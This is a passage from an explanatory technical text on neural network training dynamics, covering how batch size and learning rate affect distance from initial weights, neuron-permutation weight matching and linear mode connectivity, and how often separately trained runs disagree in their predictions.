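Hoffer and colleagues measured the distance from the start throughout the early part of training, when the learning rate is high. They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several batch sizes, each for the same number of passes. The distance grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps t at every batch size:

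$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\sim\log t$$

The slope was steepest for batches of 128 and declined for larger ones, so the same proportional increase in steps added less distance. Large-batch runs also took fewer steps, and both effects left them closer to the start.

Logarithmic growth is much slower than the square-root growth of a free random walk. If the distance were proportional to log t, with the same constant for both batch sizes, reducing the number of steps from 39,000 to 4,900 would shorten it by about 20%. In a free random walk with the same noise per step, the same reduction would shorten it by 65%. With logarithmic growth, the number of steps would have to drop enormously to explain a 3- to 10-fold difference in distance by itself. This is only a rough comparison, since Keskar and colleagues used Adam and different networks.

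Hoffer and colleagues explain the logarithmic growth by modeling training as a random walk on a rough loss surface. To travel a distance d, the weights must get past barriers whose height grows in proportion to d. The time t needed to get past a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so t grows as e^d and d grows as log t. The theory also predicts that the typical difference in loss between the starting weights and a point at distance d grows in proportion to d. Hoffer and colleagues tested this with 1,000 random moves from the starting weights and found the predicted linear relationship. However, training follows the gradient, so random moves may not be representative of the part of the loss surface that it crosses.

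They also mention a later result from Soudry and colleagues that gives logarithmic growth without any noise. In logistic regression, a simple method for separating two classes, the loss can keep falling forever if a straight boundary separates the training data perfectly. The weights then follow

$$\theta_t=\hat{\theta}\log t+\text{a bounded remainder}$$

where the direction of θ̂ depends only on the data. Two such runs would each get ever further from their start, but the distance between them would stay bounded. A random walk would also take each run further from its start, but would normally take the runs further from each other as well. The logarithmic curve alone can't distinguish these explanations, while the distance between two runs could.

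To find out why large batches gave lower accuracy, Hoffer and colleagues made three changes, one after another. They raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. They then calculated the statistics for the normalisation layers from groups of 128 images within each large batch. Finally, they lengthened training until the large-batch run took as many steps as the small-batch one. The results for the 44-layer ResNet were:

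| Training method | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.83% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 86.10% |
| Batches of 4,096, higher learning rate | 89.30% |
| Also normalising in groups of 128 | 90.50% |
| Also taking as many steps as with batches of 128 | 93.07% |

The higher learning rate and the change to normalisation also made the slopes of the distance curves more similar across batch sizes. The full set of changes removed the accuracy gap, which suggests that large batches don't inevitably lead to worse solutions. But the last change, taking the same number of steps, required 32 passes through the data for every original pass, so it increased the total amount of data processed as well as the number of steps.

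More recent work also suggests that the number of steps matters. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) tracks the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. After the same number of passes through the training data, larger-batch runs, which had taken fewer steps, resembled earlier stages of smaller-batch runs.

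Noise has its own effect when the number of steps is fixed. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) trained a small convolutional network for 39,000 steps at each of twelve batch sizes from 32 to 384. It measured the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The constant's variance was close to proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, as theory predicted. The squared random-walk distance also varies as 1/B when the learning rate and number of steps are fixed, but the experiment didn't measure distances between weights.

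### The effect of the learning rate

Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, measured how far VGG-16 moved from its starting weights when they trained it on CIFAR-100 with two different learning rates. They started from a learning rate of 0.01 for batches of 128 and scaled it up for batches of 1,024. The linear rule gave a learning rate of 0.08, and the network finished 145.76 from its start with a test accuracy of 65.4%. The square-root rule gave 0.028, and the network finished 67.44 from its start with a test accuracy of 62.5%. Training accuracy was above 99% in both cases.

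Both runs used batches of 1,024, so these two distances show only the effect of the learning rate, not of batch size. A free random walk would make the ratio of the distances equal to the ratio of the learning rates, 0.08/0.028, or 2.9. If curvature fully confined the walk, the ratio would be the square root of that, or 1.7. The measured ratio was 2.2, as one might expect if some directions are flat and others curved. Drift would also give a ratio of 2.9, so this result doesn't show that noise caused the movement.

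Granziol and colleagues also trained the same network with different batch sizes while keeping the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant. The distance from the start stayed stable, as the random-walk estimate predicts for a fixed number of passes through the data. This is better evidence about batch size than the two runs above, and it suggests that much of the usual effect comes from increasing the batch size without raising the learning rate to match.

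The linear rule can't work for arbitrarily large batches because the learning rate has an upper limit. In a direction with curvature λ, a step with a learning rate above 2/λ lands farther from the minimum than it started, and training becomes unstable. Granziol and colleagues show that the sharpest curvature calculated from a batch is roughly that of the full dataset plus a term proportional to 1/B. The second term dominates for small batches, so doubling the batch size roughly halves the sharpest curvature and doubles the highest usable learning rate. For large enough batches, the full dataset's curvature dominates and the limit stops rising.

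In their experiments with VGG-16, accuracy was stable up to batches of 512, fell slightly at 1,024 and more at 2,048, and the network failed to train at 4,096. The threshold depends on the network and the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes training on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the linear rule worked up to batches of 8,192 when the learning rate rose gradually at the beginning. Beyond the threshold, the learning rate has to be lower than the linear rule gives, and the random-walk estimate predicts that the distance from the start will fall again.

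For Adam, Granziol and colleagues found that the square-root rule kept training stable over a wide range of batch sizes, whereas the linear rule soon made it diverge. They derive the square-root rule from curvature, and it also keeps Adam's random-walk distance constant.

### Measured distances between runs

Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on two independently drawn sets of m handwritten digits, using batches of one image. Each network's distance from its start grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the distance between the two final networks grew with m in much the same way. In a separate test, the two networks in each pair trained on the same images in different orders, and the distance between them grew as fast as the distance from the start.

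This is roughly what one would expect from noise. For a fixed number of passes, a larger dataset means more steps, so the distance covered by a free random walk grows as m^0.5. But Nagarajan and Kolter trained to a fixed margin rather than for a fixed number of passes, so the exponents needn't match. Results were similar with a squared-error loss, where both distances grew at least as fast as m^0.35.

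The networks moved further apart even as they became more accurate. Their test error fell as m^−0.43, so 16 times as much data would make it about 3.3 times smaller, while making the distance from the start about 3 times larger. Two networks can label an image differently only if at least one of them is wrong, so the fall in error also reduced the maximum possible disagreement. Nagarajan and Kolter also mixed the weights of two networks trained on different data, and every mixture had the same test error as the originals. This suggests that the networks shared a basin, although they measured error rather than loss.

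Batch size should have little effect on the raw distance between wide networks with independent starts, provided that weight decay doesn't remove much of the starting weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, found that the distance from the start stayed about the same or fell as networks got wider, except for a slight increase in some very wide ones. The length of the starting weights grows as the square root of the width. In the example with starting vectors of length 20 and displacements of length 10, making the networks four times as wide would lengthen the starting vectors to 40. If the displacements stayed at 10, halving them would reduce the distance between two independent runs only from 58.3 to 57.0.

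*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) provides more direct evidence on batch size. It compares pairs of trained networks by the angle between their weight vectors and by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between matching weights. Larger batches and lower learning rates gave more similar networks and lower loss barriers. Small batches with a low learning rate gave similar values to large batches with a high one, which fits the prediction that distance depends on η/B. In fully connected networks, however, larger batches had the opposite effect, which the random-walk estimate doesn't explain.

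Kwok and colleagues found that batches four times as large made a ResNet more stable to small perturbations. This is consistent with the main pattern, but their large-batch runs also took fewer steps.

There appears to be no published measurement of how the distance between two language model runs changes with batch size. The distances for DataDecide and GPT-2 models in earlier sections come from runs that followed the same recipe. Relative distance would also be insensitive to batch size for runs that start from different weights, since these already end up near the √2 baseline. A better experiment would train several models from the same starting weights at each batch size, save their weights throughout training, and compare the lengths of their displacements and the cosines between those displacements. It would need to be run once with a fixed number of steps and once with a fixed amount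 of text.

### Batch size when every example is new

Most of the image experiments above made many passes through the same data, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. Vyas and colleagues studied whether batch size affects which function a network learns in this single-pass setting. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-5m, about five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10, and a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on C4, a collection of web text.

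They compared functions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' predicted probabilities. If one network gives two possible labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2. The experiment went as follows:

1. Train one network with small batches and another with large batches.
2. Partway through, switch the small-batch network to large batches.
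3. Compare the two networks at points where they have the same loss.
4. Compare this distance with that between two networks that used large batches throughout but had different random starts.

The CIFAR-5m run switched from batches of 32 images to batches of 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps, and the C4 run switched from batches of 64 to batches of 512. In both cases, the switched network soon became about as close to the large-batch network as two large-batch networks were to each other. Before the switch, or without it, the small-batch network was further away. Most of the difference in behaviour therefore came from noise that disappeared soon after the batches became larger, and the early small-batch training had little lasting effect on the function.

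Vyas and colleagues describe single-pass training as a noisy version of the path training would follow without gradient noise. They limit this claim to losses and functions, and say that a simple version fails for weights because neurons can be in different orders and some can be inactive. They didn't report distances between weights, so their result doesn't show whether the switched network also moved closer to the large-batch network in parameter space.

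The result also depends on using new data at every step. When Vyas and colleagues repeated a limited dataset, the large-batch networks improved faster per step at first but then levelled off, and the small-batch networks reached a lower loss on new data. In single-pass training, the large-batch networks kept their lead at every step. Batch size can therefore affect which function a network learns when it sees the same examples many times, as in the experiments of Keskar and of Hoffer. Those results may not carry over to language models that see each text once.

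## Reordering neurons before comparing weights

Reordering the neurons in one network to match those in another, separately trained network often shrinks or removes the loss barrier between them. Their weights still stay far apart, so the networks differ in more than neuron order.

### The one-basin conjecture

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions SGD finds belong to a single set, and that suitable reorderings of neurons remove the loss barrier between any two solutions in it. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified minimum width. The conjecture concerns the loss along the straight line between the reordered networks, so it could be true even if they were far apart.

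Before reordering, the barriers depended heavily on the network's design. The barrier, measured as a rise in training error, was about 0.02 for a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.90, so the merged network did no better than guessing among ten classes. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. Widening shallow networks raised it at first and then lowered it, with the peak near the size just large enough to fit the training data.

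Entezari and colleagues searched for better neuron orders with simulated annealing, a general method for problems with too many options to check one by one. They tried random reorderings and kept those that lowered the training error of the averaged network. The search achieved little when aligning five networks at once. It worked better with two, and removed the barrier completely for some fully connected networks on MNIST. It found no useful order for VGG or ResNet models.

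The main evidence was therefore indirect. In the comparison described earlier, barriers between real runs were similar to those between shuffled copies of a single trained network, both before and after annealing. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) object in *Git Re-Basin* that one would also see this if real solutions fell into several groups that no reordering could join. Members of different groups might have barriers between them, as shuffled copies do.

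Entezari and colleagues also proved a result for untrained networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons. With high probability, there is an order of the neurons for which the merged network's output is close to the average of the two original outputs. The error is at most roughly proportional to

$$h^{-1/(2d+4)}$$

Halving this bound takes 256 times as many neurons with two inputs, and 2^1572 times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The theorem shows how width could help, but it can't explain results at realistic widths.

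### Weight matching step by step

Ainsworth and colleagues developed a much faster search, called weight matching, which looks for the order of B's neurons that brings its weights closest to A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so the smallest distance is also the largest dot product between the two vectors. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
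2. Pick a hidden layer. For each neuron in A and each neuron in B, calculate a score, which is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total score.
4. Put B's neurons in the order of their partners in A, and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them.
5. Do the same for the other hidden layers, and keep making passes through the network until no layer changes.

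For layer ℓ, the table of scores is

$$S = W_\ell^{A}\,(W_\ell^{B})^{\top} + (W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}\,W_{\ell+1}^{B}$$

where the W's are the weight matrices into and out of the layer, with B's in their current order. Step 3 is a standard problem known as linear assignment, the same one a manager faces when giving each of n workers one of n jobs. Fast algorithms solve it exactly, without trying every pairing. They often work with costs instead of scores, which only changes the sign.

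For example, let A be the earlier network with two hidden neurons, whose incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights are (1, 0, 2) and (1, −1, −3). Let B have neurons (0.9, −1.1, −2.8) and (1.1, 0.1, 2.2). Treating each bias as one more incoming weight gives these scores:

| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron | −4.7 | 5.5 |
| A's second neuron | 10.4 | −5.6 |

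The total is −10.3 with B's neurons in their original order and 15.9 with them swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. This reduces the distance between the two networks from 7.25 to 0.35.

With several hidden layers, the scores in one layer depend on the order of the neurons in the layers next to it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm instead improves the order of one layer at a time. Each change raises the total score and there are only finitely many orders, so the algorithm eventually stops, though not necessarily at the best solution.

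On ImageNet, merging two 50-layer ResNets after full weight matching gave 51% accuracy, compared with about 7% when the algorithm was limited to one pass. The search took only 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for the 50-layer ResNet. In a handful of trials, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's neurons at random, and the algorithm recovered the original order exactly in three or four passes.

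### Matching by activations or by loss

A second method, activation matching, pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. It runs the same images through both networks and scores each pair of neurons by multiplying their activations on each image and adding up the products. These scores don't depend on the order of the neurons in other layers, so an assignment algorithm can find the best pairing for each layer separately. The method requires data, unlike weight matching, which needs only the two sets of weights.

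A third method searches for the neuron order that gives the merged network the lowest loss. Ainsworth and colleagues did this with a straight-through estimator, which adjusts a free set of weights by gradient descent and replaces it at each step with the nearest reordering of B. It was the most effective of the three methods but by far the slowest.

All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST. Weight matching also removed it between two 20-layer ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, which had not been done before for separately trained ResNets. The networks had to be much wider than usual. On ImageNet, weight matching reduced the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that wider networks would remove the rest.

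They also report cases where their methods fail, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG models on MNIST, and fully connected networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. Matching can therefore fail because of how a network was trained, even if the network seems ideal for it.

### Variance collapse

Even after a good match, merging can fail because averaging weakens the signals inside the network. Suppose that two matched neurons in the first hidden layer have weighted sums with variance σ² and correlation ρ across a set of images. The merged neuron's weighted sum is the average of the two, and its variance is

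$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

If the correlation between two matched neurons is 0.5, the variance of the merged neuron falls by a quarter. The next layer then receives inputs that vary less, and averaging reduces the variation again, so the output of a deep network may hardly vary from one image to the next. Jordan and colleagues named this problem variance collapse in 2022. Their correction, REPAIR, renormalises the merged network's activations to restore the lost variation.

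The problem is especially severe with batch normalisation, which stores the means and variances measured during training. These values are wrong for the merged network, so Ainsworth and colleagues recommend running training data through it and measuring them again. They had no difficulty merging networks that use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics afresh for every input.

Without this correction, part of the measured barrier can therefore come from how the experimenter merged the networks. Two studies may disagree about whether a pair of networks shares a basin only because they treated the normalisation layers differently.

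### A small barrier at a large distance

Weight matching searches for the reordering of neurons that makes the distance between two networks smallest. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured how much closer it brings them. They trained a VGG11 four times the usual width and a ResNet20 sixteen times the usual width on CIFAR-10, and fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The table gives the average distance between two networks, with the loss barrier at the halfway point in brackets. A negative barrier means the merged network had a lower loss than the average of the two originals.

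| Network and data | Before matching | Weight matching | Activation matching | Search by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 (0.035) | 742.3 (0.077) | 799.8 (0.060) |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 (0.167) | 671.4 (0.189) | 711.1 (0.119) |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 (−0.183) | 109.0 (−0.236) | 118.3 (−0.342) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 (−0.033) | 68.7 (−0.020) | 74.0 (−0.037) |

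Weight matching shortened the distance by only 7% for the two convolutional networks, and by 18% and 20% for the fully connected ones. If the original weight vectors were at right angles and equally long, a 7% reduction would raise their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.13, and a 20% reduction would raise it to about 0.36. Choosing the reordering by loss did not bring the VGG and ResNet models closer together, but the loss barriers between them were still small.

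Some reduction in distance would occur even between unrelated networks, because the algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of orders. For unrelated networks with n weights, the best cosine among N orders can be expected to be at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Ito's fully connected networks have about 930,000 weights, and their neurons can be ordered in 10^3498 ways, so choosing the best order could by chance produce a cosine of up to about 0.13 and shorten the distance by about 7%. The measured reductions of 18% and 20% are well above that, so the networks must have some real similarity. The reduction possible by chance is smaller for wide convolutional networks, which have many more weights per neuron.

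Ito and colleagues also checked whether the matched networks were close enough for distance to explain the small barriers. They predicted the barrier between each pair from the gradient and curvature of the loss at the two networks, which works well when the networks are close together. The predictions were 2.96 for VGG11 and 7.52 for ResNet20, while the measured barriers were 0.035 and 0.167. The predictions were therefore much too high, as one would expect if the matched networks are still far apart.

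Merged networks were sometimes less accurate than the originals even when the loss barrier was small. In a separate set of three merges, the merged VGG11 networks lost an average of 8.4 percentage points of accuracy, although their average loss barrier was only 0.09. The loss takes confidence into account, so a merged network can make more mistakes but have a similar loss if it is less confident when it is wrong. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks, the test loss fell to 0.073, from between 0.111 and 0.153 for the originals, but accuracy also fell slightly, from at least 98.5% to 98.3%.

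Merging can also help when networks have been trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNets on different parts of CIFAR-100, one mostly on the first fifty classes and the other mostly on the last fifty. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower loss on the full test set than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

### Why partial alignment can be enough

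Ito and colleagues explain these results using singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the input points in the direction v_i, multiplies the result by the singular value s_i, and produces an output in the direction u_i. In the hidden layers, the singular values were nearly identical across ten networks trained from different seeds. The networks differed mainly in their singular vectors, the directions u_i and v_i.

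Reordering neurons rearranges the entries of a weight matrix's singular vectors without changing its singular values. Pairs of directions with large singular values contribute most to the dot product that weight matching maximises, so the algorithm aligns those first. These directions also matter most to the output, because the inputs to a hidden layer mostly lie along them.

Suppose a layer has one singular value of 10 and 900 singular values of 1. The squared length of its weights is 100 + 900 = 1,000, so two unrelated versions of the layer are √2,000, or 44.7, apart. If reordering the neurons aligns the largest component exactly and leaves the rest unrelated, the distance falls by only 5%, to √1,800, or 42.4. But if every input lies along the direction of that largest component, the two layers produce exactly the same output, and so does their average. The remaining distance comes from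 parts of the weights that don't affect the output for these inputs.

In real networks, the match is much less complete. Ito and colleagues used an alignment score that is 1 when all the singular vectors match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Even for directions with large singular values, matched VGG or ResNet models scored only about 0.2. The merged networks aligned better with the originals, scoring above 0.8 for the fully connected networks.

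The explanation also doesn't cover the search by loss. Its alignment scores were 0.04 for VGG11 and 0.01 for ResNet20, yet the barriers were about as low as after weight matching. Aligning the large directions may be why weight matching works, but a small barrier doesn't require it.

### Adding a third network

The conjecture requires every pair of networks in the set to be connected after reordering, so evidence from one pair at a time isn't enough. Ito and colleagues matched networks B and C to A separately, then measured the barrier between B and C, which they had not matched to each other.

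After weight matching, this barrier was 0.14 for VGG11 and 0.29 for ResNet20. After the search by loss, it was 2.17 and 1.69, even though B and C each had a much smaller barrier with A. Two networks can therefore each be linearly connected to a third without being linearly connected to each other. The search by loss seems to find an order of neurons that suits only one pair of networks.

The weight matching result is better evidence for a common basin, but the merged B–C networks still lost 10 percentage points of accuracy for VGG11 and 7 for ResNet20. A test with many networks would be more demanding, because a single basin should have low loss throughout the region between them.

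### The effect of width

Weight matching left a barrier between ResNet20s of the usual width, and the barrier disappeared only when the networks were much wider. Extra width may help because a wider layer has more possible neuron orders. Ito and colleagues suggest that it may also help because large singular values make up a smaller share of the total in wider networks, so fewer directions need to match. In their experiments, extra width improved the alignment of directions with large singular values but reduced the average alignment of all directions. Stronger weight decay and higher learning rates also left fewer large singular values, which fits an earlier finding by Qu and Horvath that both make matching easier.

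Reordering may not be necessary if the networks are wide enough. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports merging separately trained networks without reordering their neurons. The fully connected networks and VGG-11s were 16 times the usual width, and the ResNet-20s 32 times. The table compares the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, with and without weight matching.

| Network and data | Original order | After weight matching |
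|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching clearly wasn't necessary, though the results varied too much between merges to show that it was harmful. Randomly shuffling the neurons before merging also left accuracy high.

The loss barrier was close to zero only after a correction called temperature calibration, which multiplies all of a network's output scores by the same number. This changes the network's confidence but not its choice of label. The correction is necessary because the merged network's outputs are too small. In a network with L layers, they are approximately

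$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{L}\big(f_A(x)+f_B(x)\big)$$

where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the original networks. With three layers, original scores of 8 and 4 for some label would give 12/8 = 1.5, a quarter of their average.

This formula follows if the two networks don't interfere with each other. Let z_A and z_B be the activations entering a layer, and W_A and W_B the two networks' weights. After averaging both, the layer computes

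$$\tfrac14\big(W_Az_A+W_Bz_B+W_Az_B+W_Bz_A\big)$$

The last two terms apply one network's weights to the other's activations. If both are close to zero, they leave the sum of what the two networks compute separately. The terms are more likely to be this small in a wide network whose weights have only a few large singular values, because the two networks can then use almost perpendicular directions. Weakening the weight decay makes large singular values more common, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters did this.

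In very wide networks, a near-zero barrier therefore doesn't show that two networks learned the same features, because the merged network may contain both networks and combine their outputs. Leaving every neuron in place counts as one of the possible orders, so these results are consistent with the conjecture. But they weaken the case that differences in neuron order cause the barriers between wide networks, since the barriers can disappear without reordering.

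### Networks with other symmetries

Reordering neurons can't undo every change that preserves a network's function. For example, no reordering will reverse a general rotation inside a transformer's attention head. Averaging a head with a rotated copy of itself makes its attention scores too small. If the queries and keys have two entries each, a rotation by an angle φ multiplies the scores of the averaged head by

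$$\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}$$

If the two heads differ by a 45° rotation, averaging their weights reduces the attention scores by 15%. A quarter turn halves the scores, and a half turn reduces them to zero, so the average of two heads that compute the same thing can be useless. A search that considers only the order of neurons could therefore report a barrier between two transformers that are identical in function. Ruling this out requires searching for the best rotation as well.

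Mixture-of-experts models contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them to use for each input. Reordering the experts and the router's weights in the same way does not change the model's output, so a matching algorithm has to pair up the experts before, or while, it pairs up the neurons inside them. If the router turns its scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, adding the same vector to the router's weights for every expert also leaves the output unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

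Other designs have too few symmetries for matching to work well. Ainsworth and colleagues list ConvNeXt among their failures. This image classifier processes many of its channels separately, which greatly limits how they can be reordered. They also suspect that separately trained narrow networks may be related by more general linear transformations, which could explain why these networks train in similar ways even though barriers remain between them after matching.

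### What a failed search shows

Finding an order with no barrier shows that the conjecture holds for that pair of networks, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because a better order may exist. A 50-layer ResNet has about 10^55109 possible orders, and no algorithm can check more than a tiny fraction of them. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

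Entezari and colleagues tested simulated annealing on shuffled copies of the same network. For any two copies, some ordering of the neurons removes the barrier, because undoing the shuffle makes their weights identical. Simulated annealing failed to find such an ordering for VGG and ResNet models, so its failure on two separate training runs was no evidence against the conjecture.

Weight matching can recover the original neuron order when one copy of a network has been shuffled. This makes its failure to lower the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' perturbed networks better evidence that no reordering would lower them. But two copies of one network match exactly in the right order, while networks from two separate training runs match only roughly, so an algorithm that succeeds on the copies could still miss the best order for the separately trained networks.

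Failures in narrow networks don't contradict the formal conjecture either, because it requires only that some sufficient width exist. A defender can always answer a failure by proposing a wider network or a better search. The conjecture is therefore a weaker scientific claim than the name "one basin" suggests, and successful alignments at ordinary widths are better evidence for it than the absence of a refutation.

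Researchers can check every order in very small networks. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, to recognise points with a negative first coordinate and a positive second coordinate. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other does the opposite. Both classify every point correctly, but a barrier remains between them in all four possible orders. The example shows that a conjecture about networks found by SGD can't extend to every good solution, so any success of reordering must depend partly on which solutions training tends to reach. It doesn't refute the conjecture itself, because SGD didn't find these two networks.

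### Curved paths of low loss

To see how a curve of low loss can avoid a barrier on the straight line, imagine a network with two weights, x and y, and the loss

$$(x^2+y^2-1)^2$$

The loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, but a path around the circle connects the same two points without raising the loss.

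In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently showed that simple curves of this kind can join separately trained networks. One way to construct such a curve is to fix the trained networks a and b at its ends and add a third weight vector c that controls the bend:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2a+2t(1-t)\,c+t^2b,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

To train the curve, one repeatedly picks a random t, calculates the loss of the network θ(t), and adjusts c to lower that loss, keeping the ends a and b fixed. If training succeeds, every network along the curve has a low loss, including the one at the halfway point, whose weights are a quarter a, half c and a quarter b.

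Tatro and colleagues showed in 2020 that reordering the neurons first makes these curves easier to find, but reordering isn't essential. Narrow networks, which are very hard to connect with a straight line, are much easier to connect with a curve.

Such curves are weak evidence that two networks found the same solution because they are easy to find. Entezari and colleagues state as a general observation that a low-loss curve can join any two good solutions of a deep network. If almost every pair can be joined this way, finding a curve doesn't help distinguish pairs that learned the same features from pairs that didn't. A straight line is a more demanding test because there is only one between any two networks, whereas an experimenter can train a curve to avoid high loss.

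As with the tanh networks described earlier, a path may also exist simply because a network has more neurons than it needs. Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that if a network is just large enough to fit its data perfectly, adding one neuron to each layer joins all its reordered copies into a single connected set of solutions. The networks along a path need only have a low average loss, so they can compute different functions and give different answers to the same input.

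## Whether distant networks behave alike

Separately trained networks usually stay far apart in parameter space even after an algorithm has reordered their neurons. They might still give the same answers, which can be tested by comparing their outputs on the same inputs.

### Comparing labels and probabilities

Suppose two classifiers each label ten photographs. One mislabels the third and the seventh, and the other mislabels the fifth and the seventh. Both have an accuracy of 80%, which doesn't show how often they disagree. They give different labels to the third and fifth photographs, so they disagree on at least 20% of the set, or 30% if they also give different wrong labels to the seventh.

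The disagreement rate uses only each network's top answer. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares all the probabilities that two networks give for the same input. If p(c) and q(c) are their probabilities for answer c, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities match, and large when an answer likely under p is very unlikely under q. Comparing labels and comparing probabilities can give opposite impressions. Probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) lead to different labels but a divergence of only 0.0008, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) lead to the same label but a divergence of 0.62.

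### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each for 64 passes through the data, changing only the random seed between runs. Their average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best run was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst.

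The evidence is against the idea that some seeds produce better networks than others. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images.

Training runs can have similar accuracy and still make different mistakes. Suppose every run gets the same 9,000 test images right, and for each of the other 1,000 it picks at random between the correct label and one wrong label. Average accuracy is then 95%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, but two runs disagree on about 500 images, or 5% of the total.

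Real images vary more in difficulty, so Jordan measured the share of runs that got each image wrong, written εᵢ for image i. If errors on different images are independent, the variance in accuracy on n images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the CIFAR-10 networks, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. From the small difference, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between runs.

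Independence here means that knowing a run got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it will get another right. Two runs' mistakes are still related, since both runs are likely to fail on the hard images. If two networks with 90% accuracy on a ten-class task made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 19% of images, but Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on 10.7%.

That figure is close to the networks' error rate, which a 2021 finding by Jiang and colleagues helps explain. When a given share of runs label an image as a cat, roughly the same share of such images are cats. Among images that 70% of runs call a cat and 30% call a dog, two runs disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If 70% of these images are cats and 30% are dogs, a single run is wrong on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 of them, also 42%. When this calibration property holds for every class, the disagreement rate between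 two runs equals their average error rate. Jordan's results fit this well, since runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images after 128 passes, and the average error rate after 64 passes was 5.58%.

Runs that perform almost equally well on familiar data can differ more on unfamiliar data. Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation in their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Similar test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two runs will be equally good at anything the test set doesn't cover. Fine-tuning can be unstable even on familiar data. On a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points for the larger version of BERT, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

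### Points along one run and separate runs

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes, so research on ensembles produced some of the early measurements of disagreement. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked why ensembles of networks that differ only in their random starts work so well. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and compared both the weights and the predicted labels.

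Fort and colleagues found that saved versions of a network from a single run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from separate starts had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other and disagreed on many more images. The researchers also created variants of one trained network, for instance by moving its weights in random directions or by drawing new weights from the range covered late in training. Many of these variants were far from the original in parameter space but made similar predictions.

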